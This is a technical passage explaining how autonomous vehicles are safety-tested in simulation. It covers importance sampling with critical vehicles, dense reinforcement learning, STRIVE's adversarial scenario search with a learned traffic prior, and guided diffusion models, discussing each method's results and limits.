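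The error is likely to be largest for rare behaviour, because recordings contain so little of it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, trained networks to predict a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead, together with a standard deviation. They then checked how far real vehicles departed from the prediction. They found that the share of departures larger than *s* predicted standard deviations closely follows

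(1 + s/a)^(1/k),

where *a* is positive and *k* is negative. With a = 5 and a typical *k* of −0.21, 3.7% of departures exceed five standard deviations. A standard bell curve puts that share at 0.00006%, and on average across the datasets it was too low by a factor of about 70,000.

Part of that gap arises because the predicted standard deviations are too small. With the same *a* and *k*, the real standard deviation is 2.2 times the predicted one, and a bell curve widened to match puts 2.3% of departures beyond five predicted standard deviations. The shape of the curve still matters further out, where the power law puts about one departure in 740 beyond 15 predicted standard deviations and the widened bell curve puts fewer than one in 100 billion.

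Chen and colleagues also simulated motorway traffic with both distributions. With the bell curve, 35.3 million simulated miles of human driving produced no crashes, although the real rate of about two per million miles would have produced around 70. With the power law, the rate was 3.1 per million miles, which did not differ significantly from the real one. Judging by the reported test statistic, that simulation contained only a handful of crashes, so it is weak evidence that the rates match. O'Kelly and colleagues used bell curves for both the network weights and each driver's actions. Their imitation method reproduces common behaviour well, but a bell curve fitted to ordinary driving may also produce too few crashes.

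A base distribution can also be too dangerous. *TeraSim* (2025) estimated that Autoware's planning module would crash once every 240 miles in simulated everyday traffic, about 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The planner may be that poor, or the simulated drivers may create too many emergencies. A tester can't tell which from the crash rate alone, so they also need to check separately how realistic the traffic is.

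O'Kelly and colleagues note that importance sampling can still find dangerous situations when the base distribution is inaccurate. The tester can also recalculate the estimate for a different base distribution by replacing *p₀* in the weights, without running new simulations. If a plausible change to the drivers' behaviour raises the estimate from one crash per million miles to 50, the tester knows not to rely on the first figure. But the recalculation works only if the original runs contain enough of the behaviour that the new distribution makes more common.

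## Choosing which vehicle misbehaves, and when

O'Kelly and colleagues made all five surrounding cars more dangerous for the entire run, and most of those changes only added noise to the weights. A group led by Henry Liu at the University of Michigan and Shuo Feng, now at Tsinghua University, instead lets traffic follow recorded behaviour and changes what one vehicle does for one moment. A manoeuvre that keeps its natural probability has a weight of exactly 1, so it adds no noise to the estimate. It is difficult to recognise the right vehicle and moment before the crash happens.

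### A library of dangerous cut-ins

The group's early work dealt with short scenes. Feng, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II*, described a cut-in by two numbers, the gap and the relative speed at the moment when the other car crosses the lane marking. They extracted 414,770 cut-ins from recordings of drivers in and around Ann Arbor, Michigan, and sorted them into 3,420 possible scenarios. The share of recorded cut-ins that match a scenario is its exposure. The probability that the ego vehicle crashes in it is its challenge. Multiplying the two gives its criticality:

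criticality = exposure × challenge.

Suppose one cut-in in 100,000 leaves a gap so short that a crash is certain. The criticality of that gap is its frequency times the chance of a crash, or 0.00001. Another gap occurs in one cut-in in 1,000 and causes a crash 5% of the time, so its criticality is 0.00005. A search for the worst case would pick the very short gap, but the other gap causes five times as many crashes, so more of the tests should use it.

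The tester does not know the challenge in advance, because the test is supposed to measure crashes. Feng and colleagues therefore estimated it with a stand-in driver, which they call a surrogate model. They used the Intelligent Driver Model, fitted to human driving.

### One second of a simulated drive

A library can't cover a long drive, because every vehicle makes a new decision every second. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), Feng, Yan and colleagues therefore calculated the criticality of each manoeuvre during the run. Every second, each vehicle in their motorway traffic chooses one of 33 actions: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 accelerations between −4 and 2 metres per second squared. The probability of each action comes from recordings of motorway driving in Michigan, and depends on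 the speeds of the vehicle and its neighbours and the gaps between them.

In a made-up example, the ego vehicle follows car A, and car B is slightly ahead in the lane to the left. The program then works through one second of traffic:

1. It looks up the natural probability of every action. B has a probability of 0.001 of moving into the ego vehicle's lane, and A has a probability of 0.0001 of braking at 4 metres per second squared.
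2. It estimates how likely each action is to lead to a crash with the stand-in driver. The result is 0.02 for B's cut-in, 0.05 for A's braking and 0 for everything else.
3. It multiplies the two numbers. B's criticality is 0.00002 and A's is 0.000005, so B becomes the critical vehicle. If every vehicle scored zero, they would all drive naturally.
4. It draws B's action from a mixture of natural and dangerous behaviour. An action's new probability is ε × its natural probability + (1 − ε) × its share of B's criticality. With ε = 0.5, the probability of the cut-in rises to 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5005.
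5. It records the weight. If B cuts in, the weight is 0.001/0.5005, or about 0.002. If B does anything else, the weight is 2. A drives naturally and has a weight of 1.
6. It moves all the vehicles forward by one second and starts again.

Suppose B cuts in, then becomes the critical vehicle again a second later and brakes hard, this time with a weight of 0.004. If the ego vehicle hits B, the run counts as 0.002 × 0.004 = 0.000008 of a crash in the estimated rate.

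Step 2 has to be fast. For one car following another, reinforcement learning computed the crash probabilities in about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. For other situations, the program predicts what the ego vehicle and its neighbour will do next, then looks up the crash probability for the car-following situation that results.

### Results on a simulated motorway

Feng and colleagues tested two driving models, neither a full driving stack. One combined the Intelligent Driver Model with a formula for changing lanes, and the other was trained by reinforcement learning. Each run covered 400 metres. The researchers counted the runs needed to narrow the 90% confidence interval to within 30% of the estimated crash rate. Plain sampling needs about 30 crashes to reach that precision.

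| | Formula-based model | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per crash | 513,000 | 1.54 million |
| Runs needed in ordinary traffic | 43.9 million | 141 million |
| Runs needed with critical vehicles | 87,400 | 23,200 |
| Speed-up | about 500 | about 6,000 |

The program changed only 1.5 to 1.7% of the manoeuvres near the ego vehicle. This made the learned model crash in 4.6% of runs, compared with about one in 6 million in ordinary traffic. After weighting, the rates for five types of collision also matched those in ordinary traffic, within the precision of the test.

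The speed-ups are approximate. When Feng and colleagues repeated the test ten times at each of three values of ε, the learned model needed between 2,270 and 9,400 runs on average, well below the 23,200 in the table.

A more important limit is that "ordinary traffic" here is a simulation. Feng and colleagues checked that its speeds and gaps matched the recordings, but not that its simulated drivers crash as often as real ones. No simulated vehicle can brake harder than 4 metres per second squared, about half as hard as the careful driver in UN Regulation 157 can brake, so emergency stops never occur. But every lane change takes one second, which gives the ego vehicle less warning than most real lane changes do. An action that never appears in the recordings has a probability of zero, and the program can't make it more likely. The crash rate also includes collisions that the other vehicle causes,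 such as when it drives into the back of the ego vehicle.

### Why long drives need a more cautious adversary

In the example, each critical moment roughly doubles the second moment of the weights and so halves the effective number of runs. This does little harm over 400 metres, which contain only one or two critical moments. At the same rate, a 25-kilometre trip would contain about 100, and the second moment would reach 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. If B cut in with a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.5, the second moment after 100 critical moments would be only about 2.3, but crashes would be rarer. The best probability therefore depends on the situation.

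A neural network could learn that probability, but it has to learn from crashes, which are rare. Reinforcement learning calculates how the network should change from each recorded moment, then averages these contributions. Most moments in traffic are uninformative. Their contributions average to zero, but each one varies randomly, and the combined noise can obscure the contributions that matter. The curse of rarity hampers training in this way, and Liu and Feng prove how much removing the uninformative moments helps.

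Let *X* be the contribution of one sample, μ its average and *r* the share of samples that are informative. Replacing the contribution of every uninformative sample with zero leaves the average unchanged. The variances per sample, with all samples and with only the informative ones, are

σ²(all) = E[X²] − μ²

σ²(informative) = r × E[X²] − μ².

The second equation requires an independence assumption: the average squared size of a contribution must be the same for informative samples as for all samples. Dividing that equation by *r* gives E[X²] − μ²/r, which can't be larger than E[X²] − μ². Therefore

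σ²(all) ≥ σ²(informative)/r,

and discarding the uninformative samples cuts the variance by a factor of at least 1/r.

For example, suppose every contribution is +1 or −1 and 1% of samples are informative. Uninformative samples give either value equally often, while informative ones give +1 three times out of four. The true average is then 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. With 10,000 samples, the standard error is 0.01, twice the true average. Setting the uninformative samples' contributions to zero reduces the standard error to 0.001, a fifth of the true average.

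Without the independence assumption, the theorem guarantees only that the variance does not increase. If uninformative samples always contributed exactly zero, removing them would not reduce the variance. Liu and Feng argue that the assumption is reasonable early in training, when a randomly initialised network produces similar noise everywhere. The benefit should shrink once the network has learned that these samples don't matter.

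The theorem also assumes that the tester can tell which samples are informative. Near misses are informative as well as crashes, because they show which actions prevent a crash. But the first several seconds of a run that ends in a crash may have no bearing on the crash.

### Dense reinforcement learning

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applies this by deleting uncritical states from the training data and joining up the rest. In theory, a state is uncritical if nothing the other vehicles do at that moment changes the probability of a crash. In practice, the program uses the criticality measure to find these states.

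One simulated crash in the study shows why it helps to remove uncritical steps and join the rest. A car cuts in and forces the ego vehicle to brake, and 2.8 seconds later a car from behind changes lanes and causes a crash. At ten steps per second, 28 uncritical steps separate the two moves. Removing those steps puts the moves next to each other in the data, so the reward for the crash reaches the cut-in directly.

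In this experiment, a network controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the ego vehicle and earned a reward for every crash. Each vehicle had 33 actions, so there were 33⁸ (about 1.4 trillion) possible combinations every tenth of a second. Dense reinforcement learning discarded 99.3% of the steps. If the theorem's assumption holds, this should reduce the variance by a factor of at least 140. The network learned to raise the crash rate with this method, but made no progress with ordinary reinforcement learning at the same settings.

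To estimate a crash rate, Feng and colleagues gave the network a much smaller task, which was to set the probability of one dangerous manoeuvre by one vehicle. The criticality measure selects both the vehicle and the manoeuvre. Each crash reduces the network's reward in proportion to the crash's weight, because a single crash with a large weight can distort the estimate.

If the network's actions generate its training data, it can avoid this reward's penalty by no longer producing the crashes that are hardest to evaluate. The estimated crash rate is then too low, as it was when Feng and colleagues tried this. They therefore collected the training data with a fixed rule that assigned the dangerous manoeuvre a probability of 1%.

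The table shows how many runs are needed to reach the same precision as in 2021. The simulated runs use a driving model, and the track runs use a real car.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Dense reinforcement learning | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 400 m, two lanes | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulation, 4 km, two lanes | 29 million | 13,000 | 2,200 |
| Simulation, 25 km, three lanes | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
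| Simulation, German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

These counts leave out the training, which ran on 500 processor cores. For the 400-metre test, Feng and colleagues checked the result against 234 million runs in ordinary traffic. At the estimated rate of 1.58 crashes per 10 million runs, those runs contained about 37 crashes. That is enough to roughly confirm the overall crash rate, but a comparison by type of crash relies on only a few examples of each type.

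### A real car among virtual ones

For the track tests, a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware drove on a 4-kilometre motorway loop at the American Center for Mobility and on the urban roads at Mcity, both in Michigan. As in the later Mcity tests with virtual traffic, a simulator sent the car the positions of the other vehicles, so the tests did not cover perception. The simulator sent these positions by radio, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds.

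The speed-up of more than 100,000 is relative to a baseline of 25 million test runs in ordinary traffic. That baseline was calculated from the estimated crash rate rather than driven, so any error in the rate also changes the speed-up. The rate must have been about 1.2 crashes per million tests on the motorway track and 1.4 on the urban one. The error bars may also be too narrow, because the weights are uneven and there were only 117 or 156 tests.

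The traffic was also simpler than in the main simulations. Feng and colleagues expected even accelerated testing to take around 10,000 laps in realistic traffic, too many for a university group, so they replaced the recorded behaviour with randomised versions of standard driving formulas. The track tests show that the method works with a real car in the loop, but not how often that car would crash on a public motorway.

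### When the stand-in drives differently

The method focuses on situations in which the stand-in driver would crash. In the 2021 experiment, the formula-based model under test used the same two formulas as the stand-in, so it was an easy case. The learned model was a better test of how the method handles a mismatch, but a commercial driving stack could differ much more from the stand-in.

Suppose a driving stack has a fault that the stand-in lacks, and the fault causes one crash in 2 million ordinary runs. The program does not classify the situations that trigger the fault as dangerous, so it does not make them more frequent. A series of 87,400 runs then has only about a 4% chance of containing such a crash, so the estimate usually leaves the fault out. If the crash occurs, it may have a weight near 1 instead of a few millionths, which would raise the estimate to at least one in 87,400, more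 than 20 times the rate of the formula-based model. The average over many such series would be correct, but a tester normally runs only one.

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, identify the same weakness and use several stand-ins. They weight each stand-in and adjust the weights during testing so that the weighted average of the crash probabilities matches the tested vehicle's as closely as possible. If one stand-in has a crash probability of 0 for a particular cut-in, another has 0.04 and the tested vehicle has 0.03, weights of 25% and 75% give 0.03. The actual calculation fits the weights to all situations at once. To learn the tested vehicle's crash probabilities, the program uses a form of dense reinforcement learning that concentrates on situations where the current weighted average has the largest error.

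Yang and colleagues report that this was more efficient than the 2021 method in overtaking scenarios with one vehicle ahead and one other vehicle. But a mixture can't correct an error that all the stand-ins share. For example, if none of them ever crashes in a certain situation, the mixture won't crash there either.

*Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that can correct such errors when there are enough tests. It trains a neural network to predict where a stand-in fails, then retrains it at intervals on results from the system under test. With few tests, it adjusts only the shares in a mixture, because a full network would need too much data. A fixed proportion of tests still comes from the base distribution, so the method would eventually reach every possible failure, but in a limited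 test it would reach unexpected failures no faster than plain sampling.

### Failures that build up through several vehicles

The 2021 method selects at most one vehicle at a time, on the grounds that most crashes involve few vehicles. Feng and colleagues cite US figures for 2018, in which crashes with one or two vehicles accounted for 91.5% of fatal injuries. These figures support their choice, but a count of the vehicles in a crash may leave out a driver who forced someone to swerve and then drove on.

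The critical vehicle can change from second to second, so the method finds some crashes that involve several vehicles. In one, a car cuts in, and the ego vehicle changes lanes to avoid it and hits another car that is also cutting in. But the method can raise the probability of a wrong move for only one vehicle in any given second. If two vehicles each have a natural probability of 0.001 of making the wrong move, both do so once in a million such moments. With one vehicle's probability raised to 0.5, the combination still occurs only once in 2,000.

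Dangers that begin with a harmless-looking move are also a problem. Suppose a lorry pulls up alongside the ego vehicle and stays there, blocking its escape route when the car ahead brakes ten seconds later. If the program doesn't rate the lorry's move as dangerous, the lorry will make it only as often as it would in natural traffic. Dense reinforcement learning would even delete that moment from the training data. Feng and colleagues say the criticality measure must cover all the truly critical states, but a measure based on only about the next second may miss some of them.

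The network that controlled eight vehicles produced a crash in which three cars surrounded the ego vehicle, but it was trained to cause crashes, not to estimate their probability. The 2021 and 2023 studies both describe an extension to several critical vehicles as straightforward. The formula for the weights extends easily, but the crash probabilities are harder to calculate because the program would have to evaluate 33² = 1,089 pairs of actions for two vehicles and 35,937 combinations for three.

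### Pedestrians

None of the experiments from 2019, 2021 and 2023 controlled a pedestrian. Mcity describes the 2023 work as removing the long periods when drivers and pedestrians behave as expected, but all the simulated road users in that study were vehicles. The 2024 overtaking tests also contained only vehicles. Feng and colleagues say that their approach extends to other road users if there are enough recordings.

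Some of that data exists. Sensors at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit record the speed and direction of pedestrians as well as cars, according to CCAT's *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time*, a notice from the transport research centre that helped fund the 2023 study. But the recordings would have to show how often people step out in front of an approaching car, for each distance and speed of the car. If nobody in them steps out 15 metres ahead of a car, that action has a probability of zero and the method never tests it.

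The traffic model also assumes that all road users choose their actions independently in each second. As with ten independent COMMOTIONS pedestrians at a kerb, this would make group crossings far too rare, which would make the estimated crash rate wrong too.

Tests with hidden pedestrians would need a different stand-in. In the parked van example, the ego vehicle hits the pedestrian because it detects them too late. A stand-in that receives everyone's exact position would brake in time, so the program would classify the pedestrian as harmless and choose someone else. For the program to identify the danger, the stand-in would need the same blocked view as the ego vehicle.

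## Changing every vehicle in a scene at once: STRIVE

The Michigan group's method raises the danger from one vehicle at a time, so it can overlook a threat that several vehicles create together. STRIVE starts from a recorded traffic scene and changes the movements of all the other vehicles at the same time, until one of them collides with the ego vehicle. It does not choose that adversary in advance. In *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021) tested STRIVE on the planner, their term for the part of a driving stack that predicts, plans and controls.

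### A code for each vehicle

A search that altered every path directly would soon have cars driving through each other or off the road. STRIVE instead searches among movements that a generative model has learned from recordings. The model is a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three neural networks:

- The encoder takes a vehicle's recorded past and future movement and summarises them in a code of 32 numbers.
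- The decoder turns the codes of all the vehicles back into movement.
- The prior network receives only the past movement and the map, and predicts which codes are probable. It outputs a bell curve for each of the 32 numbers.

The model is "conditional" because it takes the past and the map as given. From the same past, different codes produce different futures, such as turning or stopping. Training penalises the model when the decoded movement differs from the recording, when the encoder's codes differ from what the prior network predicted, and when vehicles collide. The second penalty matters most for the search, because the prior network can then be used to measure how normal a new code is.

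A single number in a code need not have a clear meaning. In *Multi-Agent Scenario Generation in Roundabouts with a Transformer-enhanced Conditional Variational Autoencoder*, Li, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained a similar model on pairs of vehicles at a German roundabout, using a code of 20 numbers for each pair. Some of the numbers mainly affected when a vehicle entered or left the roundabout, or how fast it drove, but others were harder to interpret.

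STRIVE's decoder advances in half-second steps. At each step, it takes account of where the other vehicles are and outputs an acceleration and a change in turning rate for each vehicle. A standard formula for the motion of a car converts these into a new position, so a vehicle cannot slide sideways even if its code is very improbable.

Rempe and colleagues trained the model on cars and trucks from nuScenes, using 2 seconds of past movement to predict the next 6 seconds. Each vehicle's code has 32 numbers, more than the 24 outputs that cover those 6 seconds (12 steps with two outputs each), so the code does not make the space smaller. It is useful because the prior network can rate any code and the decoder makes the vehicles respond to one another.

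### Four penalties and one likely adversary

The search uses gradient descent. At each step, it adds several penalties into one total, calculates how that total would change with each number in each code, and moves all the numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the total. With ten other vehicles, there are 320 numbers. One backward pass through the decoder calculates how each of them affects the total, whereas testing them one at a time would take 320 extra runs per step.

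| Penalty | What raises it |
|---|---|
| Approach the ego vehicle | Distance between the ego vehicle and the others |
| Stay probable | Codes that the prior network considers unlikely |
| Stay near the recorded scene | Codes far from those of the original movements |
| Avoid other collisions | Other vehicles overlapping each other or leaving the road |

If the first penalty treated all vehicles equally, they would all converge on the ego vehicle. STRIVE therefore multiplies each squared distance *d*² by a share,

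δ = exp(−d) / the sum of exp(−d) over all vehicles and time steps.

In the "stay probable" penalty, a vehicle with a larger share gets a smaller weight, ranging from 1 for a vehicle with no share to 0.005 for one with the entire share. The table shows the calculation for three vehicles at a single time step.

| Vehicle | Distance to the ego vehicle | Share of the approach penalty | Weight of "stay probable" |
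|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 m | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| B | 5 m | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| C | 20 m | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The search mostly pulls A towards the ego vehicle and gives it some freedom to drive abnormally, while B and C must keep driving as people normally do. If A gets within 1 metre of the ego vehicle while B stays at 5, A's weight for driving normally falls to 0.02. The weight for staying near the recorded scene varies in the same way, between 0.05 and 0.5. The search doesn't pull vehicles behind the ego vehicle towards it, because the driver behind is usually to blame for a rear-end collision.

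Rempe and colleagues exempt the likely adversary because their training data contains no collisions, so a vehicle that has to drive normally can hardly cause one. But their comparison suggests that the exemption contributes little. They removed the penalty for leaving the recorded scene and ran the search with and without the exemption. With it, the collision rate was 34.6% and 80% of the collisions were avoidable. Without it, the rate was 30.5% and 76% were avoidable, and the adversary's codes were far more probable. A tester who cares most about realism could therefore drop the exemption and lose fairly few collisions.

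### Replacing the planner with something differentiable

To calculate the slopes, the search needs to know how the ego vehicle would respond to a small change in the traffic. The planner under test may be ordinary program code that provides no slopes, and STRIVE treats it as a black box. The ego vehicle therefore gets a code of its own, which serves as a stand-in for the planner. Each of the 200 steps of the search works as follows:

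1. The decoder turns all the codes into movements.
2. The real planner drives through the scene while the other vehicles follow their decoded paths.
3. The program adjusts the ego vehicle's code so that its decoded path gets closer to the one the real planner took.
4. The program calculates the slopes from the decoded path and changes the other vehicles' codes.

The stand-in only has to imitate the planner in one scene at a time. At the end of the search, its position differed from the real planner's by 1.23 metres, about a third of a car's length. This figure covers only scenes with an avoidable collision, so the error may be larger where the search failed. Searching a scene with ten vehicles took 6 to 7 minutes. Rempe and colleagues also estimated slopes by running the planner repeatedly with slightly different traffic, which was about 40 times slower and took several hours per scene, even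 with a single adversary.

### Results, and a second search for a way out

The team began with 1,200 recorded 8-second sequences, some of which overlapped. For each one, they sampled 20 possible futures from the model and discarded the sequence if no vehicle ahead came within 10 metres of a moving ego vehicle. This left 496 scenes. The main test used a rule-based planner that follows lanes but cannot switch between them.

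| | Original scenes | Altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes with a collision | 1.2% | 27.4% |
| Average acceleration of the ego vehicle | 1.63 m/s² | 1.91 m/s² |
| Relative speed at impact | 8.5 m/s | 9.7 m/s |

STRIVE raised the number of collisions from about 6 to about 136. Some of these may have been unavoidable, for example because several cars boxed in the ego vehicle. STRIVE therefore runs a second optimisation, which keeps the other vehicles on their paths and changes the ego vehicle's code to find a probable path without a collision. The search covers 8 seconds instead of 6, so that the ego vehicle does not avoid one crash only to make another inevitable. It found a collision-free path for 86.8% of the collisions, or about 118. About one in ten of the 1,200 original sequences therefore yielded an avoidable collision.

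This check is lenient because the second search has access to the whole future. In one scene, it avoids a crash in a roundabout by not entering, although there is no sign of danger at that moment. CARS replaced the ego vehicle with a reference driver that could only brake, and this driver avoided just 7.3% of the collisions that STRIVE had generated against a different planner.

The check can also be too strict. Rempe and colleagues ran their planner with 432 combinations of settings in both groups of scenes. On average, 29.8% of the combinations avoided the collision in scenes where the second search had found a way to do so, compared with 11.8% in scenes where it had not. The check therefore separates easier scenes from harder ones, but it rejects some collisions that even this simple planner can avoid.

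To see whether the learned model helped, the team also built a simpler attacker that directly controls one vehicle's acceleration. They compared the two on a planner that replays the recorded drive, using 139 scenes in which both caused a collision. STRIVE's adversary accelerated about half as hard (0.98 m/s² vs 2.00 m/s²) and left the road in fewer scenes (10.8% vs 16.5%), and more of its collisions were avoidable (83.5% vs 73.4%).

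### What happened in scenes with many vehicles

In scenes with 20 or more vehicles, the collision rate was 21.2%, almost as high as in smaller scenes. The codes for 20 vehicles contain 640 numbers, far too many for a grid search. This result shows that gradient descent can handle a large joint parameter space when a learned model supplies the gradients.

The similar collision rates do not show that STRIVE can find failures that require many vehicles. The average nuScenes scene has 11.4 road users, and only two of the 496 scenes had more than 50. Most large changes were to the codes of vehicles within 10 metres of the planner, as expected from the shares in the first penalty. If only four of the 50 vehicles in a scene matter, the scene is hardly more difficult than one with four vehicles. Rempe and colleagues explain the similar collision rates in the same way.

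STRIVE also tested a version without the weighting or the penalty for leaving the recorded scene, so that every vehicle attacked at once. Collisions rose to 45.9% of scenes, but only 58.1% of those were avoidable. Avoidable collisions therefore occurred in about 27% of scenes, barely more than the 24% with the full method, and the adversaries accelerated much harder.

Coordinated vehicles must play different roles. STRIVE sometimes produced this by accident, when a car ahead braked suddenly, the ego vehicle braked too, and a third vehicle hit it from behind. Nobody had to program this chain of events, and a search with one preselected adversary could not have altered both cars. But the team did not want rear-end collisions, so they added a penalty to discourage them. The lorry that blocks an escape route would be hard for STRIVE to find, because the penalties favour vehicles that get close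 to the ego vehicle. A vehicle that just blocks the way helps only indirectly, by influencing the path that the decoder predicts for the ego vehicle.

### Trying to repair the planner

Rempe and colleagues then used the collisions to improve the rule-based planner. They tried the 432 combinations of its settings, including top speed, maximum acceleration and allowed collision risk, and kept the one with the fewest collisions. The table shows the results on separate test scenes. The hard scenes are STRIVE collisions that at least one combination of settings could avoid.

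| Planner | Collisions, ordinary scenes | Collisions, hard scenes | Impact speed, hard scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on ordinary scenes | 4.6% | 68.6% | 10.5 m/s |
| Tuned on ordinary and hard scenes | 6.0% | 51.4% | 13.9 m/s |
| Two sets of settings with a learned switch | 4.6% | 54.3% | 10.9 m/s |

Adding the hard scenes made the planner worse at ordinary driving, and its remaining crashes in hard scenes happened at higher speeds. According to Rempe and colleagues, no single set of settings suits both situations, and settings that let the planner escape an attack are too aggressive for normal traffic. The crash rate in ordinary scenes could not have fallen to zero, because the recorded vehicles do not react to the planner. It was 3.2% even with the best settings for each scene.

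To solve this, they added a second set of settings for emergencies and a neural network that decides when to switch to it. This removed the harm to ordinary driving and kept most of the benefit. However, they trained and tested the switch on collisions from STRIVE, so it may have learned to recognise STRIVE's attacks rather than dangerous traffic in general. In most of the head-on collisions, no settings helped, because avoiding the collision would have required a lane change. This is arguably the more useful result, since it shows the developer which function is missing.

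*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) proposes training the driving software and the adversary in turn. As the software improves, the adversary learns to exploit its remaining weaknesses. The adversary is trained to lower the same reward that the software is trained to raise, and this reward covers progress and comfort as well as collisions. This should reduce the risk that fixing one kind of crash makes ordinary driving worse, but that depends on how well the reward represents good driving.

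### Limits of STRIVE, and two related methods

STRIVE gives the planner the exact position of every vehicle, so it cannot find perception failures. Its simulated futures last 6 seconds, which is too short for dangers that take ten seconds to develop. The planner reacts to the other vehicles, but they follow fixed paths within each run. The learned model also makes STRIVE less likely to generate behaviour that is rare in the recordings, even when it is realistic. For example, Rempe and colleagues found that STRIVE had difficulty making a parked car pull out, which city drivers have to expect.

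The main experiments contained no pedestrians or cyclists. In a small demonstration, the team trained the model on all types of road user and caused collisions with a pedestrian and a cyclist. They had to choose the adversary beforehand, and the ego vehicle only replayed its recorded drive, so the demonstration did not test a planner that could have braked.

An earlier method, *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021), can test a full driving stack, including perception. It alters recorded paths within physical limits and simulates laser-scanner data to match. It uses black-box search, which needs no gradients. Some of its scenarios alter several vehicles at once, but Rempe and colleagues point out that it is difficult to keep many adversaries plausible without a learned model of traffic.

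*KING* (2022) uses slopes as STRIVE does, but calculates them with a simple formula for vehicle motion instead of a learned traffic model. It caused collisions more often than black-box methods and needed less computation. Training on its scenarios also made learned driving policies significantly better at avoiding collisions. Hard scenes can therefore improve a driver that learns from them, even though they were difficult to use for tuning a fixed set of rules.

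### How guidance steers a diffusion model

Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 replaces STRIVE's autoencoder with a diffusion model. The tester can push the result towards danger while the model removes the noise, without retraining it. This is called guidance:

1. The program starts with random noise in place of the future paths.
2. The model estimates what the paths would look like without the noise.
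3. A formula rates the estimated paths, with a lower value for more danger, and the program calculates its slope.
4. The program shifts the paths slightly towards danger, removes some of the noise and returns to step 2.

Many methods add guidance only in the last steps, when the estimate of the finished paths is reliable. Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, write the intended result as

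p(x) ∝ q(x) × exp(−β × E(x)),

where *q(x)* is the probability of a movement under the unguided model, *E(x)* is the value from the formula and β is the strength of the guidance. Suppose an ordinary cut-in has q = 0.1 and E = 4, while a dangerous one has q = 0.001 and E = 0. Without guidance, the ordinary cut-in is 100 times as common. At β = 1 it is less than twice as common, and at β = 2 the dangerous one is 30 times as common. A movement with a probability of almost zero under the model stays rare unless the guidance is very strong, so guided diffusion shares STRIVE's difficulty with the parked car.

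The formula resembles the gradual penalty in neural bridge sampling. But exact guidance is too hard to compute, so these methods approximate it, and their samples have no exact weights for estimating a failure rate.

### One guided car on a motorway

Pal and colleagues wrote a separate formula for each manoeuvre. The cut-in formula is the average squared sideways distance between the adversary and the centre of the ego vehicle's lane. The braking formula penalises the adversary for travelling further than a braking car would. If a car at the target speed would cover 10 metres in 2 seconds and the model predicts 16, the penalty at that moment is 6² = 36. A tester can combine the two formulas so that a distant car brakes to close the gap and then cuts in.

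A third formula uses time-to-collision. Aiming the adversary at the ego vehicle's current position often caused abrupt crashes that left the planner no time to react, so the researchers aimed it at where the ego vehicle would be slightly later, as happens when a driver misjudges a merge.

They tested two planners, themselves diffusion models, in 25 scenes from recordings of human driving. With a combined cut-in and braking manoeuvre, collisions that were the ego vehicle's fault rose from 4% to 23% for one planner and to 26% for the other, a difference of less than one scene. The planners differed more clearly in overall driving score, where the one that did better in ordinary traffic fell from 85 to 54 and the other fell from 80 to 67. In the scenes the team examined closely, both planners braked but never tried to steer around the other car.

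Pal and colleagues selected the scenes and the adversaries by hand and acknowledge that this may have introduced bias. The diffusion model controlled only the adversary. The other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model, and everyone not in a vehicle repeated their recorded movements.

### Up to 64 road users in a closed loop

*Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (Phoolari, Kara and colleagues, 2026) presents a diffusion model that generates the movements of up to 64 road users together. Principal component analysis compresses each road user's planned accelerations and turning rates over the next 8 seconds into 32 numbers. The model removes noise from all the road users' numbers jointly, so that their plans fit together. The simulator carries out the first tenth of a second of these plans, and then the model plans again from the new situation,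 so the road users can react to what the ego vehicle has done.

Planning this often requires speed. A second network first proposes six likely futures for each road user, and the diffusion model starts from noise centred on these proposals. It then needs only five steps, which take 91 milliseconds, compared with 411 for 25 steps. Without guidance, 4.8% of road users were in a collision and 3.3% left the road, compared with 11.7% and 9.1% when they followed a simple rule-based model. In a scene with 64 road users, 4.8% is still about three in unintended collisions. Some collisions in a guided scene may therefore be simulation errors rather than the result of dangerous driving.

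For dangerous scenes, Phoolari and colleagues treat the encounter as a chase. The program alternates between changing the adversary's plan to increase the danger to the ego vehicle and changing the ego vehicle's plan to help it escape. *Versatile Behavior Diffusion for Generalized Traffic Agent Simulation* (2024) describes an earlier version that updates the adversary more often than the ego vehicle, which gives the adversary an advantage. Because the adversary's plan is developed against an ego vehicle that tries to escape, it should be less likely to depend on the ego vehicle doing nothing.

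The next table shows the effect of stronger guidance in 100 scenes. The realism figure measures how far accelerations and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) differ from recorded driving, so lower is better.

| Guidance | Adversary hits the ego vehicle | Adversary leaves the road | Impact speed | Realism figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 18.9% | 2.8% | 4.2 m/s | 0.53 |
| Medium | 33.6% | 3.9% | 6.1 m/s | 0.58 |
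| Strong | 47.8% | 5.8% | 7.8 m/s | 0.66 |

The tester can therefore choose how dangerous to make the traffic, but every increase in danger makes it less realistic. Phoolari and colleagues do not check which collisions were avoidable or name the software that drove the ego vehicle, so the 47.8% measures how strong the attack is rather than any weakness in a driving stack.

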